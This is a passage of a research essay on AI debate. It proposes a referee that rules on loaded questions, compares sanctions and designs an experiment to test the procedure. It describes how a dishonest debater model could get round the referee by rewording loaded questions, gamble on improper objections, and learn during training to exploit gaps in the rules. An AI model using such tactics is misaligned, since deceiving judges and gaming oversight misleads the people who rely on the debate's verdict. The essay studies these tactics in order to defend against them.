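A questioner could get around the limit on rewording by lodging reworded versions of a loaded question as new questions. If the referee misses 20% of loaded questions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A ruling should therefore cover the presupposition, however the question is worded. Once the referee has ruled that nothing in the record establishes a rise, it should return every later question that assumes one, unless the questioner lodges new grounds. This would also make wrong rulings last longer. If the referee mistakenly found no support for the claim that floating ice displaces water, the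 honest debater would have to lodge better grounds before asking any question that relied on displacement.

### Choosing a sanction

The referee could respond to an improper question in four ways, each with a different cost when the ruling is wrong.

| Sanction | Effect on a debater that asks loaded questions | Effect of a wrong ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | It can try again, so it has little reason to stop | The questioner uses up its one rewording |
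| Strike | It loses the question | The debate judge may miss a useful answer |
| Lose the turn | It loses the question and a chance to argue | An opponent's claim may go unanswered |
| Lose the debate | It loses everything it could have won | The referee has decided the debate |

Losing the debate for a single improper question would be too harsh a penalty with the referee in the first example. An honest debater that asked five sound questions would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of getting at least one wrong strike and losing. If it took three strikes to lose, that chance would fall to about 3%, but a dishonest debater could safely ask two loaded questions in every debate.

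The threat of losing also has the least effect on a debater that is already losing. Barnes and colleagues similarly argue that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to make any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed. Such a debater has little to lose by risking the whole debate on a loaded question. A fixed deduction from its score, applied whether it wins or loses, would still deter it.

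Rephrasing is the best response to a first fault because it sets an honest debater back the least. But the referee's reasons have to be right. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without giving it comments, the share rose to 87%. A mistaken referee could similarly lead an honest debater to spoil a good question. The referee should therefore name the presupposition at fault, and the questioner should be able to keep its wording if it can offer better grounds.

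If the reworded question is still loaded, the referee should strike it and deduct a fixed number of points. A debater that keeps doing this should lose a turn. A debater should lose the debate only for misconduct that software can prove, such as altering a quotation or attributing an invented passage to a source that the referee holds.

### An experiment to test the procedure

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested court-style rulings on questions in an AI debate. The Chinese simulation comes close, but it doesn't compare trials with and without rulings on questions. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a system in which two agents question each other and then a judge agent reads the complete transcript.

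An experiment could compare six versions of the same debates.

| Version | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| No questions | Whether questioning helps at all |
| Questions without rules | How much harm loaded questions do |
| Questions and a checklist for the debate judge | Whether a cheaper remedy works as well |
| Random strikes, as frequent as the model referee's | Whether any benefit comes from good rulings or just from fewer questions |
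| The full procedure with a model referee | Whether the proposal works |
| The full procedure with rulings by human experts | How much a better referee would add |

The checklist follows a suggestion by Liu and colleagues to ask judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Among people who judged their detective stories, those who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't show that a checklist would help, because people may have cited physical evidence more often in the easier stories.

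The researchers should plant a loaded question in each debate that allows questions, with the honest debater asking it in half of these debates and the dishonest debater in the other half. They could then distinguish a shift in verdicts towards whoever asked the question from a change in accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did with rhetorical devices. The debates should also include sound questions whose presuppositions are true but disputed by the opponent, since a suspicious referee is most likely to strike those.

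Both people and models should judge the debates, because Carro and colleagues found that debate affected the two groups differently. The judges should give an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. After the verdict, the researchers should also ask them whether the planted presupposition is true, because a judge could pick the right debater and still believe that there was extra water. The other main measures are the share of loaded questions that reach the judge, the share of sound questions that the referee strikes, and the computing and reading time each debate takes.

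The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues found allows a rough estimate of how many human judges this would take. If loaded questions shift verdicts by the same amount and the full procedure removes the whole shift, the researchers would need about 1,060 people, split between the full procedure and questions without rules, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the procedure removed only half of the shift, they would need about 4,200 people, at a cost of around $20,000 at Liu and colleagues' pay rates. Testing the remaining versions would take more people, so it would make sense to try all six on model judges first.

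A second stage should train debaters under each version. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use and didn't study what debaters would learn for themselves. Rules that stop a planted question might fail against a debater that has spent thousands of debates looking for gaps in them, so the researchers should measure the judge's accuracy throughout training. If the full procedure did no better than random strikes, the referee's rulings would add nothing. If it did no better than the checklist, the checklist would be preferable because it needs no referee and gives a dishonest debater no objections to abuse.
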